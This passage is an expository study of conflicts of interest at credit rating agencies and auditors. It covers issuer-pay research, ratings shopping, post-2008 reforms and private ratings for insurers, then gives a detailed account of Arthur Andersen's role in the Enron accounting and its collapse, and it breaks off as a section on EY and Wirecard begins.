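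A company that pays for its rating may also be more willing to share financial information with the agency, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) offers this as another explanation for the rise in grades. In that study, the more optimistic grades of issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. Their default forecasts also became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that still charged investors. If this explanation is right, S&P's old grades may have been too low.

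Both studies find that ratings rose, but they give different explanations. The rise among weak borrowers fits both, since a company with poor published figures can gain either by pressuring an analyst or by showing her a promising order book. The link to higher fees is harder to explain by better information, unless analysts also worked harder on the bigger bonds.

Over a long relationship, a rating agency can learn more about a company, and the company can learn how to influence the agency. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) compared otherwise similar companies and found that those with longer relationships had better ratings. These companies did not default less often, though they should have if the agency had learned something good about them, and investors demanded a discount on their bonds. So some of the leniency was probably real, but a fifth of a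 rating category is much smaller than the later downgrades of mortgage securities from AAA to junk.

### Agencies that charge investors

A few agencies still rely on subscriptions for their income. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with one of them, Rapid Ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less often and was slower to identify companies heading for default. Moody's deliberately avoids frequent changes, but its ratings still lagged after the study adjusted for that. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately.

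A subscriber-paid rival may improve the ratings of an issuer-paid agency. Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by subscribers, began covering different companies at different times. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. After coverage began, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. A rival opinion makes an agency's mistakes easier to notice, which raises p, the chance of exposure in the reputation argument.

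According to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, the differences between S&P's grades and Egan-Jones's partly reflect grade inflation by S&P, and they also seem to lead some companies to borrow from lenders such as banks instead of selling bonds. In the study's model, grade inflation does harm even when investors know about it, because they cannot tell which grades are too high and so mark down honest borrowers as well.

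Egan-Jones has biases of its own. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* reports that Egan-Jones rated a company more optimistically, downgraded it later and was less accurate about it when more subscribers held its securities. Research described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) found that Egan-Jones favoured bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. One would expect this bias from an agency whose subscribers need less capital when grades are high. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for material misstatements in its application for registration, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

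Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies, including S&P and Fitch. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Their chart for S&P and Egan-Jones, reproduced by the investment newsletter writer Klement, plots the share of defaults each agency predicted against its false alarms. S&P did better over both one year and three. S&P and Fitch differed even though issuers paid both, so the payment model explains only part of an agency's quality.

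According to White, Egan-Jones was the only registered agency in 2013 that charged only investors. So most of what economists know about investor-paid ratings comes from one small firm.

### Did competition from Fitch lower standards?

Many politicians and regulators thought more competition would make ratings better. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten company bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, and its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

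S&P's and Moody's ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A typical difference in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) was associated with an increase equivalent to raising about one company in five by one notch, the smallest step on the scale. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduced the estimate to about one in nine. Ratings also became a poorer guide to default. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Those ratios come from one version of the test and are based on few defaults, about 1 per cent of the sample.

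Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict anyway. Becker and Milbourn checked for this and found that accounting figures did not become worse predictors in those industries. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, repeated the comparison with a different correction for unobserved features of industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence from Fitch is therefore weaker than the evidence from 1974, which compares two grades of the same bond.

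If Becker and Milbourn are right, S&P's ratings got worse when Fitch competed with it for issuers. This fits with Xia's finding that the ratings got better when Egan-Jones competed with S&P for investors.

### How shopping inflates honest ratings

A rating can be too high even if no agency gives in to anyone. Suppose a bond deserves an A, and its issuer asks three agencies for provisional grades and publishes only the best one. Each agency makes honest mistakes, which average zero and have a standard deviation of one notch. The published rating is then too high by an average of 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches. It is above the correct grade seven times out of eight, because it is too low only when all three agencies err downwards (½ × ½ × ½).

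The table varies the number of agencies, what the issuer publishes and the size of the errors.

| Agencies asked | Grades published | Average inflation if errors are one notch | If errors are two notches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The only one | 0 | 0 |
| Two | The better one | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| Three | The best one | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| Three | The best two, averaged | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Three | All three, averaged | 0 | 0 |
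| Five | The best one | 1.16 | 2.33 |

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models what happens when issuers can collect several ratings and publish the best one. In the model, agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by shopping. They disagree more about a complicated bond, so shopping inflates its published rating even though each agency's estimate is unbiased. Adding more agencies increases the inflation. Letting investors order the ratings reduces the bias but may leave nobody willing to pay for any.

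Shopping also penalises strict agencies. If the three are equally strict, each wins a third of the work. An agency wins about 63 per cent if its standards are one notch more lenient than the others', and about 11 per cent if they are one notch stricter. Managers can notice this effect even if no client threatens them.

In the model in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012), agencies can inflate grades on purpose, and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate more in booms, when there are more trusting investors and less risk that a failure will damage an agency's reputation. Competition can make matters worse because it gives issuers more grades to choose from. One proposed remedy is to make issuers pay before they see a grade and make agencies publish every grade.

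Shopping for ratings is much harder with company bonds than with mortgage securities. Becker and Milbourn found that S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95 per cent of the company bonds that Fitch rated, so a company could rarely suppress a bad grade from either. For mortgage securities, agencies gave banks free previews and earned the fee only if the bank picked them. This may be one reason issuer fees did so much more damage in that market.

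### Two defences of issuer fees

The usual defence of charging issuers is that it makes ratings free to everyone. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows that payment by investors is efficient only if something stops them from free-riding on each other's purchases. In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but never take over the market, partly because other investors free-ride. Investors who don't subscribe also do worse, because subscribers pick the good bonds and leave them the rest.

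The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the agencies' record. Even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years, so the ratings did contain some information. But a capital rule that treats AAA as nearly safe depends on the level of the rating as well as the ranking, and an agency could raise every security by four notches without changing the ranking.

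In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuer fees inflate ratings but thinks that abolishing them would not make ratings accurate. Lucas used to analyse structured products at UBS and later worked at Moody's. His evidence comes from the two years after June 2007, when the market for new subprime securities collapsed. Banks had issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and issued almost none after the end of 2007. S&P therefore had no new fees to win by rating existing bonds generously, and its ratings were under intense public scrutiny.

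S&P was still slow to correct its ratings. In April 2008 UBS analysts predicted losses on 292 of the 400 bonds behind a widely followed subprime index. S&P still rated a third of those 292 investment grade, including 24 rated AAA. In July the analysts listed 257 bonds they expected to lose everything, and all of them did. S&P still rated 39 of those investment grade. Lucas concludes that after decades of selling to issuers S&P had lost the ability to analyse credit, and that changing how it was paid would not restore that ability.

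It is strong evidence against one explanation, that S&P kept grades high to win the next mortgage deal. But S&P had other reasons to delay downgrades, since each one admitted an earlier mistake while investors were preparing to sue. Lucas also measures S&P against forecasts from the bank where he worked at the time, although the July list turned out to be right. And two years may be too short for an agency to hire better analysts. Lucas himself blames issuer fees for the loss of skill, so he is really arguing against expecting quick results from ending them. He would instead require agencies to earn at least as much from selling research to investors as from rating issuers. Issuers' fees currently bring in about 20 times as much.

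### What regulators changed after 2008

Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, made the first attempt to stop ratings shopping. In 2008 he agreed with the three big agencies that banks would pay them for reviewing a mortgage deal even if they were not chosen to rate it. He hoped that an agency could then stay strict without losing its fee. Lucas points out that banks had no reason to commission a review from an agency they knew to be strict, and says they do not. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro wanted both payment up front and publication of every grade, but the agreement required only the first.

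The SEC tried to encourage second opinions by amending its Rule 17g-5. Since 2010, whoever arranges a structured security has had to make the data it gives the hired agency available to rival agencies. A rival could then publish an unsolicited rating and embarrass an agency that had been too generous. Lucas thinks the rule has probably produced no such ratings, because rating a complicated security and monitoring it for years is expensive and nobody pays for the work.

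In 2006, Congress also made it easier for new agencies to register. Newcomers have few ways to attract issuers other than giving higher grades. Lucas cites a Wall Street Journal analysis of 30,000 ratings, which found that the smaller agencies DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar tended to grade the same bonds higher than the big three did in most kinds of structured security.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the 2008 financial crisis, relied on oversight and liability and let issuers keep paying for ratings. It created an Office of Credit Ratings at the SEC to examine every registered rating agency each year. It also ordered regulators to remove ratings from federal rules and exposed the rating agencies to new liability, which an SEC waiver then undercut.

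Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that these reforms failed. He found that regulations still referred to ratings widely and that institutions still relied on them mechanically. The annual examinations turned up many failures, some in mortgage ratings, but regulators imposed little discipline. Their reports did not name the agencies responsible, so clients and investors could not tell which ones to avoid. Lucas is more hopeful about the rules. He notes that bank regulators no longer use ratings and that state insurance regulators have stopped using them to set capital for mortgage securities, so agencies now have less of a captive market there.

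### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change proposed by Senator Al Franken of Minnesota. A board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have chosen the agency that gave each structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid. In the example above, the assigned agency's grade could be a notch too high or too low, but it would be right on average. The issuer could have bought more ratings afterwards but could not have hidden the first.

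The amendment was dropped in negotiations with the House of Representatives. The final act told the SEC to study the idea and then to set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. The SEC was to use Franken's plan unless it found a better one. In December 2012, SEC staff issued a report that proposed a public discussion but did not recommend an assignment system. The commission held the discussion in May 2013 but has never written a rule to set up an assignment system.

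Opponents had two serious objections. First, investors might take a government board's choice of agency as an endorsement, just when Congress was telling regulators to stop relying on ratings. The Senate had passed an amendment removing ratings from federal law on the same day as Franken's. Second, an agency with guaranteed work has little reason to do it well. Lucas expects agencies to cut costs if they are assigned at random for fixed fees. A board that gave more work to agencies with better records would meet this objection, but it would need years of defaults to judge them by. A later section describes a test of random assignment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

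### Private ratings and insurers

American life insurers have moved much of their money into private credit, meaning untraded loans that investment funds and other lenders make directly to companies. Insurers can usually use private ratings to determine how much capital to hold against these loans, and SEC staff think rating agencies face stronger competitive pressure on private ratings than on public ones.

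The NAIC, which sets these capital standards for the state regulators, counted 8,152 privately rated securities on insurers' books in 2023, up from 2,850 in 2019. In 2025 it reported that the agencies had graded 109 such securities an average of 2.74 notches higher than its own analysts had. Shopping among three equally strict agencies would produce a gap that large only if their honest errors had a standard deviation of more than three notches. Lenient standards therefore seem a likelier cause, unless the NAIC's analysts were too strict. The sample was also small, and securities that reach the NAIC's analysts may not be typical.

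Agencies and insurers could reasonably reply that a regulator's grade is one more opinion, and that its analysts may know less about a loan than the agency that studied it. The NAIC has compromised. Since 2022 it has required insurers to file the agency's written reasons with most new private ratings. From January 2026 its analysts may challenge a rating they believe is at least three notches off, and the insurer can argue its case before they replace the grade for capital purposes. Smaller errors will stand, so a loan that deserves BB can still count as investment grade if an agency rates it BBB-, two notches higher.

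## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron spent years building deals around the accounting rules that decide which debts and losses belong to a company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, advised on many of the deals and then approved the resulting accounts. Auditors ought to have less room for leniency than rating agencies, because they check what has already happened, while ratings are forecasts and hard to prove wrong. But the rules Enron exploited left room for leniency in audits too.

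Enron began as a pipeline business, and by the late 1990s it also traded gas and electricity contracts on a huge scale, which required an investment-grade credit rating. It was also investing heavily in power plants, broadband and young technology companies that would bring in little cash for years. More borrowing would have endangered the rating, and selling new shares would have divided the profits among more shares. So Enron moved assets and debts into separate entities that it left out of its accounts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), these entities held about $27 billion of the $60 billion of assets that Enron counted as its own in October 2000.

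### The 3 per cent rule

A company normally has to include in its accounts any entity it controls. The rules made an exception for special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for one narrow job. A company could leave one out if an independent owner controlled it and had supplied at least 3 per cent of its capital at the owner's own risk. Lenders could supply the other 97 per cent, and the company could guarantee their loans.

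Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, give the fullest account of how Enron used this exception. All three were Enron directors, although Powers and Troubh joined the board only after the scandal broke. They could not compel anyone to testify, and they say that Andersen showed them some of its papers but allowed no interviews. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that his firm had refused to cooperate and said that Enron had stopped trying to involve it (CNN/Money, *Berardino refutes Enron claim*, 2002). In *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, Andrews (2002), a senior partner at the firm, called the investigation a "self-review" meant to shift blame from the board. The directors' account of who was to blame therefore calls for caution, but their description of the deals rests largely on contracts and internal records, and Andersen admitted some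 of the errors to Congress.

Chewco was the first of the entities that later brought Enron down. Enron and CalPERS, the California pension fund, had owned an investment partnership together since 1993, and because they shared control, Enron left the partnership's debts out of its own accounts. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its half for $383 million. Enron needed a new partner quickly, so Andrew Fastow, who ran its finance group, had his subordinate Michael Kopper set up Chewco to buy the stake.

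Chewco needed about $11.5 million of independent money, 3 per cent of the price, but no outside investor would provide it. Kopper and a friend put in $125,000. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it an investment. When Barclays wanted security, the partnership Chewco was buying into wired the bank a $6.6 million cash deposit. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, about 1.3 per cent of the price. Enron guaranteed most of Chewco's remaining debt.

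Andersen billed Enron $80,000 for reviewing Chewco in 1997. Berardino told Congress that the firm knew a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million and accepted the money as independent capital, but did not know about the deposit that secured it. Andersen's papers show that it had traced the $16.6 million payment to Chewco that funded the deposit. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether its staff followed the money further. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron* said Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. If so, Andersen was deceived, though it could have asked Barclays what security the bank held.

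Andersen knew about the next arrangement. In June 1999 Enron's board allowed Fastow, by then its chief financial officer, to run a private partnership called LJM1 that would do business with Enron, which put him on both sides of every deal. A larger partnership, LJM2, followed that autumn. Benjamin Neuhausen, a technical specialist at Andersen, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, that the idea was terrible and that he could not see why any sane director would approve it. Duncan replied that he "couldn't agree more". Andersen asked for the board's approval and went along with the arrangement.

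Late in 1999, just before Enron closed its quarterly accounts, the LJM partnerships bought stakes in seven assets that Enron wanted off its books. Enron later bought back five of them, some within months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in three of these deals to protect LJM from loss, which would make those purchases loans in effect. They acknowledged that some of the repurchases may have had innocent explanations.

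### A hedge made of Enron's own shares

LJM's other purpose was to hedge, which normally means paying an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron had bought shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, for $10 million. By May 1999 they were worth about $300 million, but Enron had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year. Any fall in their price would reduce Enron's reported profit, and no outsider would insure so large a holding at a sensible price. Enron therefore set up an entity under LJM1, gave it Enron shares, and had it promise to cover the losses. Vincent Kaminski, an Enron analyst, later estimated a 68 per cent chance that the entity would be unable to pay.

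In 2000 Enron built four more entities on this plan and called them the Raptors. This example uses round numbers loosely based on the first. Enron gives a new entity 10 million of its own shares, worth $600 million at $60 each. Because the entity may not sell them for three years, Enron values them at a third less and accepts an IOU for $400 million in return. LJM2 puts in $30 million of cash as the independent money. The entity then promises to cover any loss on a set of Enron's investments.

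If those investments fall by $200 million, Enron records the loss but also a $200 million gain on the entity's promise, so its profit does not change. The entity then owes Enron $600 million. Whether it can pay depends on Enron's share price.

| Enron's share price | What the entity owns | What it owes Enron | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 | $830m | $600m | None |
| $60 | $630m | $600m | None |
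| $50 | $530m | $600m | $70m |
| $40 | $430m | $600m | $170m |
| $30 | $330m | $600m | $270m |

Even at a share price of $60, which fully covers the debt, the entity settles it by returning the 10 million shares. Enron gets back what it gave away, and its investments are still worth $200 million less. The "gain" is the one-third discount on the shares, which Enron gave the entity at the start. A real insurer would have paid $200 million in cash whatever the share price. Accounting rules generally forbid a company to count a rise in its own shares as profit, and the Raptors were a way around that rule.

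At lower prices the promise fails just when Enron needs it. Falling investments hurt Enron's shares too, so the two were likely to drop together, like the mortgage pools inside a CDO. The rating agencies may have misjudged that connection. Enron's managers knew about theirs, and notes on a presentation to a board committee in May 2000 record that the plan "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility". (P&L means profit and loss.)

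LJM2's money was hardly at risk. Before any hedging began, Enron paid each of the three Raptors that held its shares $41 million for an option that made little commercial sense, and the Raptor passed about that much on to LJM2. Having recovered its investment at a profit, LJM2 had no reason to haggle over the hedges. In mid-September 2000, the two sides agreed to hedge shares in a company called Avici, which then stood at about $95. They dated the agreement 3 August, when the shares had peaked at $162.50, which allowed Enron to offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened.

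The remaining Raptor held shares in New Power, a company Enron had created, and was meant to insure Enron against a fall in the price of the same stock. Enron sold it the shares at $10.75 each, with Andersen's agreement, a few days before New Power went public at $21. By mid-November the shares were trading below $10.

By the end of 2000, two of the Raptors could not cover what they owed Enron, and Enron avoided reporting the shortfall by having all four guarantee each other for 45 days. In a December memo, Andersen's Houston team wrote that it had consulted two partners in Chicago and that the guarantee was acceptable. According to an amended version dated October 2001, the Chicago partners had advised that it was not. In March 2001 Enron gave the Raptors rights to more of its own shares, worth over $800 million, which let it report a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million.

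| Quarter | Reported profit | Profit without the Raptors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2000 | $364m | $295m |
| October to December 2000 | $286m | -$176m |
| January to March 2001 | $536m | $281m |
| April to June 2001 | $530m | $490m |
| July to September 2001 | -$210m | -$461m |
| Total | $1,506m | $429m |

The figures for the last quarter exclude the $710 million charge that Enron took when it closed the Raptors in September 2001, with its shares at $27. Enron also had to reduce its shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Most of that reduction came from a basic mistake. Enron had issued shares to the Raptors in exchange for IOUs and counted the IOUs as new capital. Enron's accountants say that Andersen approved the largest of these entries in early 2001, but Andersen apparently disputes this.

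In November Enron restated its accounts for earlier years to include Chewco and the Rhythms entity. This cut its reported profit for 1999 by 28 per cent and raised its reported debt by between $561 million and $711 million in each year from 1997 to 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for work on Chewco and the LJM deals, including about $1.3 million for the Raptors, on top of its audit fees. Powers and colleagues concluded that Andersen gave advice at every stage of the Raptors and that Enron followed that advice. An auditor in that position has to judge its own work, and a partner who finds a fault must tell the client that the advice it paid for was wrong.

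### The doubts inside Andersen

In February 1999 Duncan told the audit committee of Enron's board that some of the company's accounting pushed the limits and that others might take a different view, but that Andersen supported it. The board therefore knew the accounting was risky, and its members later cited Andersen's support as their reason for accepting it.

Two years later Andersen's partners were worried enough to discuss dropping Enron, but they decided to keep it as a client. They met on 5 February 2001, and one of them, Michael Jones, summarised the discussion in an e-mail the next day. They had talked about Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, and how much of Enron's reported profit came from the partnerships. They also discussed whether Andersen's fees, which they imagined reaching $100 million a year, might make it look dependent on Enron. Fees of that size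 did not trouble them, provided the work was of the right kind.

Andersen described the meeting where it considered dropping Enron as a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Reviewing risky clients every year is sensible, but Enron's audit committee should have been told about Andersen's doubts, and Powers and colleagues found that it was not. A week after the meeting, Duncan told the committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures about Fastow's partnerships and would give the accounts a clean opinion.

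Carl Bass belonged to the Professional Standards Group, the specialists whom Andersen's audit teams consulted on difficult accounting. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes e-mails from 1999 onwards in which he objected to Enron's partnerships. Late in 2000 he questioned a deal that would let Enron record a $50 million gain on a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. The service never got beyond small trials, but Enron recorded the gain and added a similar one the next quarter.

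Enron's managers complained about Carl Bass. "Client sees need to replace Carl," an Andersen executive wrote in notes quoted in Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed*, and in March 2001 Andersen stopped Bass from handling questions about Enron's accounts. Bass protested in an e-mail that Enron seemed to know everything his colleagues said about its accounts. He had met an Enron employee who already knew him as the man who would not let the company do things. The audit team should have presented the decisions as the firm's own, because telling Enron who objected allowed the client to complain about him personally.

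Bass's removal also undermined an already weak safeguard. Press reports at the time said that Andersen was unusual among the big firms in letting the partner in charge of a client overrule the specialists. Under DeAngelo's definition, an auditor has to both find a fault and report it. Several people at Andersen had found the main faults at Enron, but the others would have seen that Bass was removed after pressing the point.

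Bass's record is in dispute. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) lists him among seven Andersen accountants accused over the Enron audits. The board later revoked his licence and that of another partner, Thomas Bauer, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. The decision astonished some academics, and a former accounting professor told CBS News that Bass deserved a medal. The board was judging whether he had met professional standards, which an auditor may fail to do even after objecting to a client's accounts.

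### How a small client can be a large one

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress that some of the $27 million was for tasks that auditors normally do, such as tax work and reviewing documents for share issues. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion, so Enron supplied less than 0.6 per cent of it. If auditors won't risk their reputation to keep one client, as the reputation argument holds, Andersen should have been almost impossible to corrupt.

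Suppose that every client yields the same profit per dollar of revenue and that a scandal over Enron would drive away all the others. Andersen as a whole would then do better by refusing Enron's wishes if the chance of exposure was above 0.6 per cent. But if Enron brought in a quarter of the Houston office's revenue (an invented figure), and the office's managers cared only about their own results, they would do better by refusing only if the chance was above a third. Enron was Duncan's main job, so his position was much like that of the audit partner in the first section's example, who gained by signing.

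A firm can correct for this by pooling profits, moving partners between clients and giving specialists a veto. Andersen did too little of this, and some of its policies made the problem worse. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2002 that a programme called 2X inside the firm encouraged partners to bring in two dollars of non-audit work for every dollar of audit fees. Under 2X, a partner's success depended on the goodwill of the managers he was auditing. Laboratory studies of auditors, discussed in a later section, suggest that such a partner may come to believe what suits his client without deciding to cheat.

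Still, auditors do not generally seem to go easier on large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2001) compared companies by their importance to the local office of the big firm that audited them. It found that offices were no more lenient with their larger clients and if anything stricter, perhaps because a large client's failure brings larger lawsuits. Enron's importance to the Houston office explains why its auditors were tempted, but most offices with a dominant client seem to resist that temptation.

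### Do consulting fees go with worse audits?

From early 2001, American companies had to publish what they paid their auditors, so economists could compare those fees with the quality of the accounts. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, used the filings of about 3,000 companies. Because quality is hard to observe, they looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One was a profit that just met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, and another was a share of profit not yet received as cash that was unusually large for the company's line of business. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit work from their auditor showed more of both.

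The same pattern could appear without any weakness in the auditor. A company that is growing fast or merging hires more consultants, and its profits are also harder to predict. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the tests, adjusting for each company's performance, and found no systematic evidence of weaker auditing.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied a warning that only the auditor can issue. An auditor who doubts that a company will survive the next year must say so in the audit opinion. Managers hate these warnings, which can frighten off lenders, so an auditor afraid of losing fees might hold them back. Among more than 1,100 companies in financial trouble, those that paid high non-audit fees were no less likely to get a warning. DeFond and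 colleagues thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

The two main studies may both be right, because they measure different things. An auditor who gives a clean opinion to a company that soon goes bankrupt is likely to be exposed, but few outsiders can tell when a company's profit is slightly too high. Fees would therefore probably influence an auditor's judgment of profits first. Frankel's measure might have picked up Enron's Raptor gains, which were profits that never arrived as cash. DeFond's could not have, because Enron did not look distressed when Andersen signed its last opinion.

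A third measure is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found no consistent link between restatements and fees for designing information systems or doing internal audits, two services that worried regulators. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors restated less often, presumably because the auditors learned something from the tax work. On balance, the research gives little reason to think that consulting fees made the average audit worse. But a study of averages can easily miss a few very bad cases, and Enron was enough to persuade Congress to ban most consulting for audit clients in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

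### Was Andersen worse than its rivals?

Andersen had failed before Enron. Its client Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. Andersen's auditors found many of the errors but let the company correct them slowly over later years. In June 2001 the firm paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over these audits and promised not to break the securities laws again.

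Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, examined about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After controlling for size, region, industry and year, they found that Andersen's clients restated their accounts no more often than clients of the other large audit firms. Restatements are rare, so the test could have missed a modest difference. A national average could also hide a local problem. Krishnan (2005) studied only Houston and found that Andersen's clients there were slower to recognise bad news in their profits than rival firms' clients.

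If Andersen as a whole was no worse than its rivals, then they faced much the same temptations and prosecutors closed an ordinary firm. The Houston result suggests that audit quality depends more on the office that does the work than on the firm that signs the opinion, but people who rely on audits usually know only the firm's name.

### The shredding

On 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, sent a reminder of the firm's document policy, which told staff to keep the final papers that supported an audit and discard drafts, notes and e-mails. According to the opening statements in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), Duncan called an urgent meeting on 23 October, after learning that the SEC had begun an inquiry into Enron, and told his managers to comply with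 the policy. They shredded paper and deleted files until 9 November, when Andersen, having received an SEC subpoena, told them to stop.

Temple told investigators she had meant to ensure the team kept proper records of its main conclusions. Companies commonly have document retention policies, and discarding drafts is normally legal. But Andersen's senior managers knew from the Waste Management case what investigators would ask for. Scores of people took part in destroying documents, and the committee's staff could not find anyone who had objected.

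Andersen disclosed the shredding on 10 January 2002 and fired Duncan five days later. Enron dismissed Andersen that week. In April, prosecutors charged Duncan with corruptly persuading others to destroy documents (Justice Department, *Information*, 2002). He pleaded guilty and testified against the firm.

### How Andersen lost its clients

Andersen's disgrace tested the reputation argument. If investors value an auditor's reputation, shares in its other clients should fall when it loses its good name. Chaney and Philipich studied large Andersen clients in *Shredded Reputation* (2002). In the three days around the shredding announcement, these companies' shares fell by about 2 per cent relative to the market, and shares in the Houston office's clients fell further. Chaney and Philipich concluded that investors now trusted the companies' accounts less.

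Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal*, attributed the fall in the share prices of Andersen's clients to other news. Many of those clients were in the energy business, where shares were falling for other reasons. When they compared Andersen's clients with similar companies that used other big auditors, they found little sign that investors had penalized companies for using Andersen. Because Houston is full of energy companies, this explanation most weakens the finding that clients of Andersen's Houston office lost more than others, which had looked like the best evidence that Andersen's damaged reputation hurt its clients.

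Another difficulty is that shareholders can sue an auditor over false accounts, so they lose something if the auditor looks likely to go bankrupt, whatever they think of its work. Germany limits such claims, so it is a better place to study the effect of reputation. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008), in *Does Auditor Reputation Matter?*, studied the reaction there when ComROAD, a KPMG client, turned out to have invented nearly all its sales. Shares in KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3 per cent over the main events, and more of those clients than usual changed auditor. Investors do seem to care about an auditor's reputation, though the Andersen episode is a poor place to measure how much.

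Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that nearly 95 per cent of the Andersen clients he studied stayed until prosecutors indicted the firm for obstruction of justice in March 2002. Shareholders had known about Enron's false accounts since November and Andersen's shredding of documents since January. The companies that analysts and the press followed most closely tended to leave first. An indicted auditor might soon lose the right to audit public companies, so the later departures had little to do with anyone's opinion of Andersen's work. The reputation argument assumes that a certifier will lose its other clients when its failures are exposed, but most of these clients left only after a criminal charge.

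A jury in Houston convicted Andersen in June 2002. Several jurors said afterwards that they had based their verdict on an e-mail in which Temple asked Duncan to alter a memo about an Enron press release, not on the shredding. The firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August, and many of its partners moved to the four remaining big firms and took clients with them.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to destroy documents, and the judge had told the jury it could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed it was acting lawfully. Rehnquist (2005), in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*, wrote that the instructions required strikingly little culpability. The court also held that the jury should have been required to link the shredding to a particular official proceeding that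 Andersen had in mind. The court did not decide whether Andersen was innocent or review its audits.

The Supreme Court's ruling could not revive Andersen, and Congress had already replaced the relevant law, as Hasnas points out in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. Prosecutors did not retry the case, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea. Andersen had employed 28,000 people in the United States before the indictment but had only a skeleton staff by the time it won, according to Greenhouse in *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*.

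## EY and Wirecard

EY audited Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, for more than a decade. Its main failure seems to have come earlier in the audit than Andersen's, when it was gathering evidence. For years it accepted a trustee's letters as proof that Wirecard held large sums of cash abroad, apparently without asking the bank to confirm this. Several people at Andersen saw what was wrong with Enron's accounts before the firm signed them, but no court or regulator has found the same of EY.

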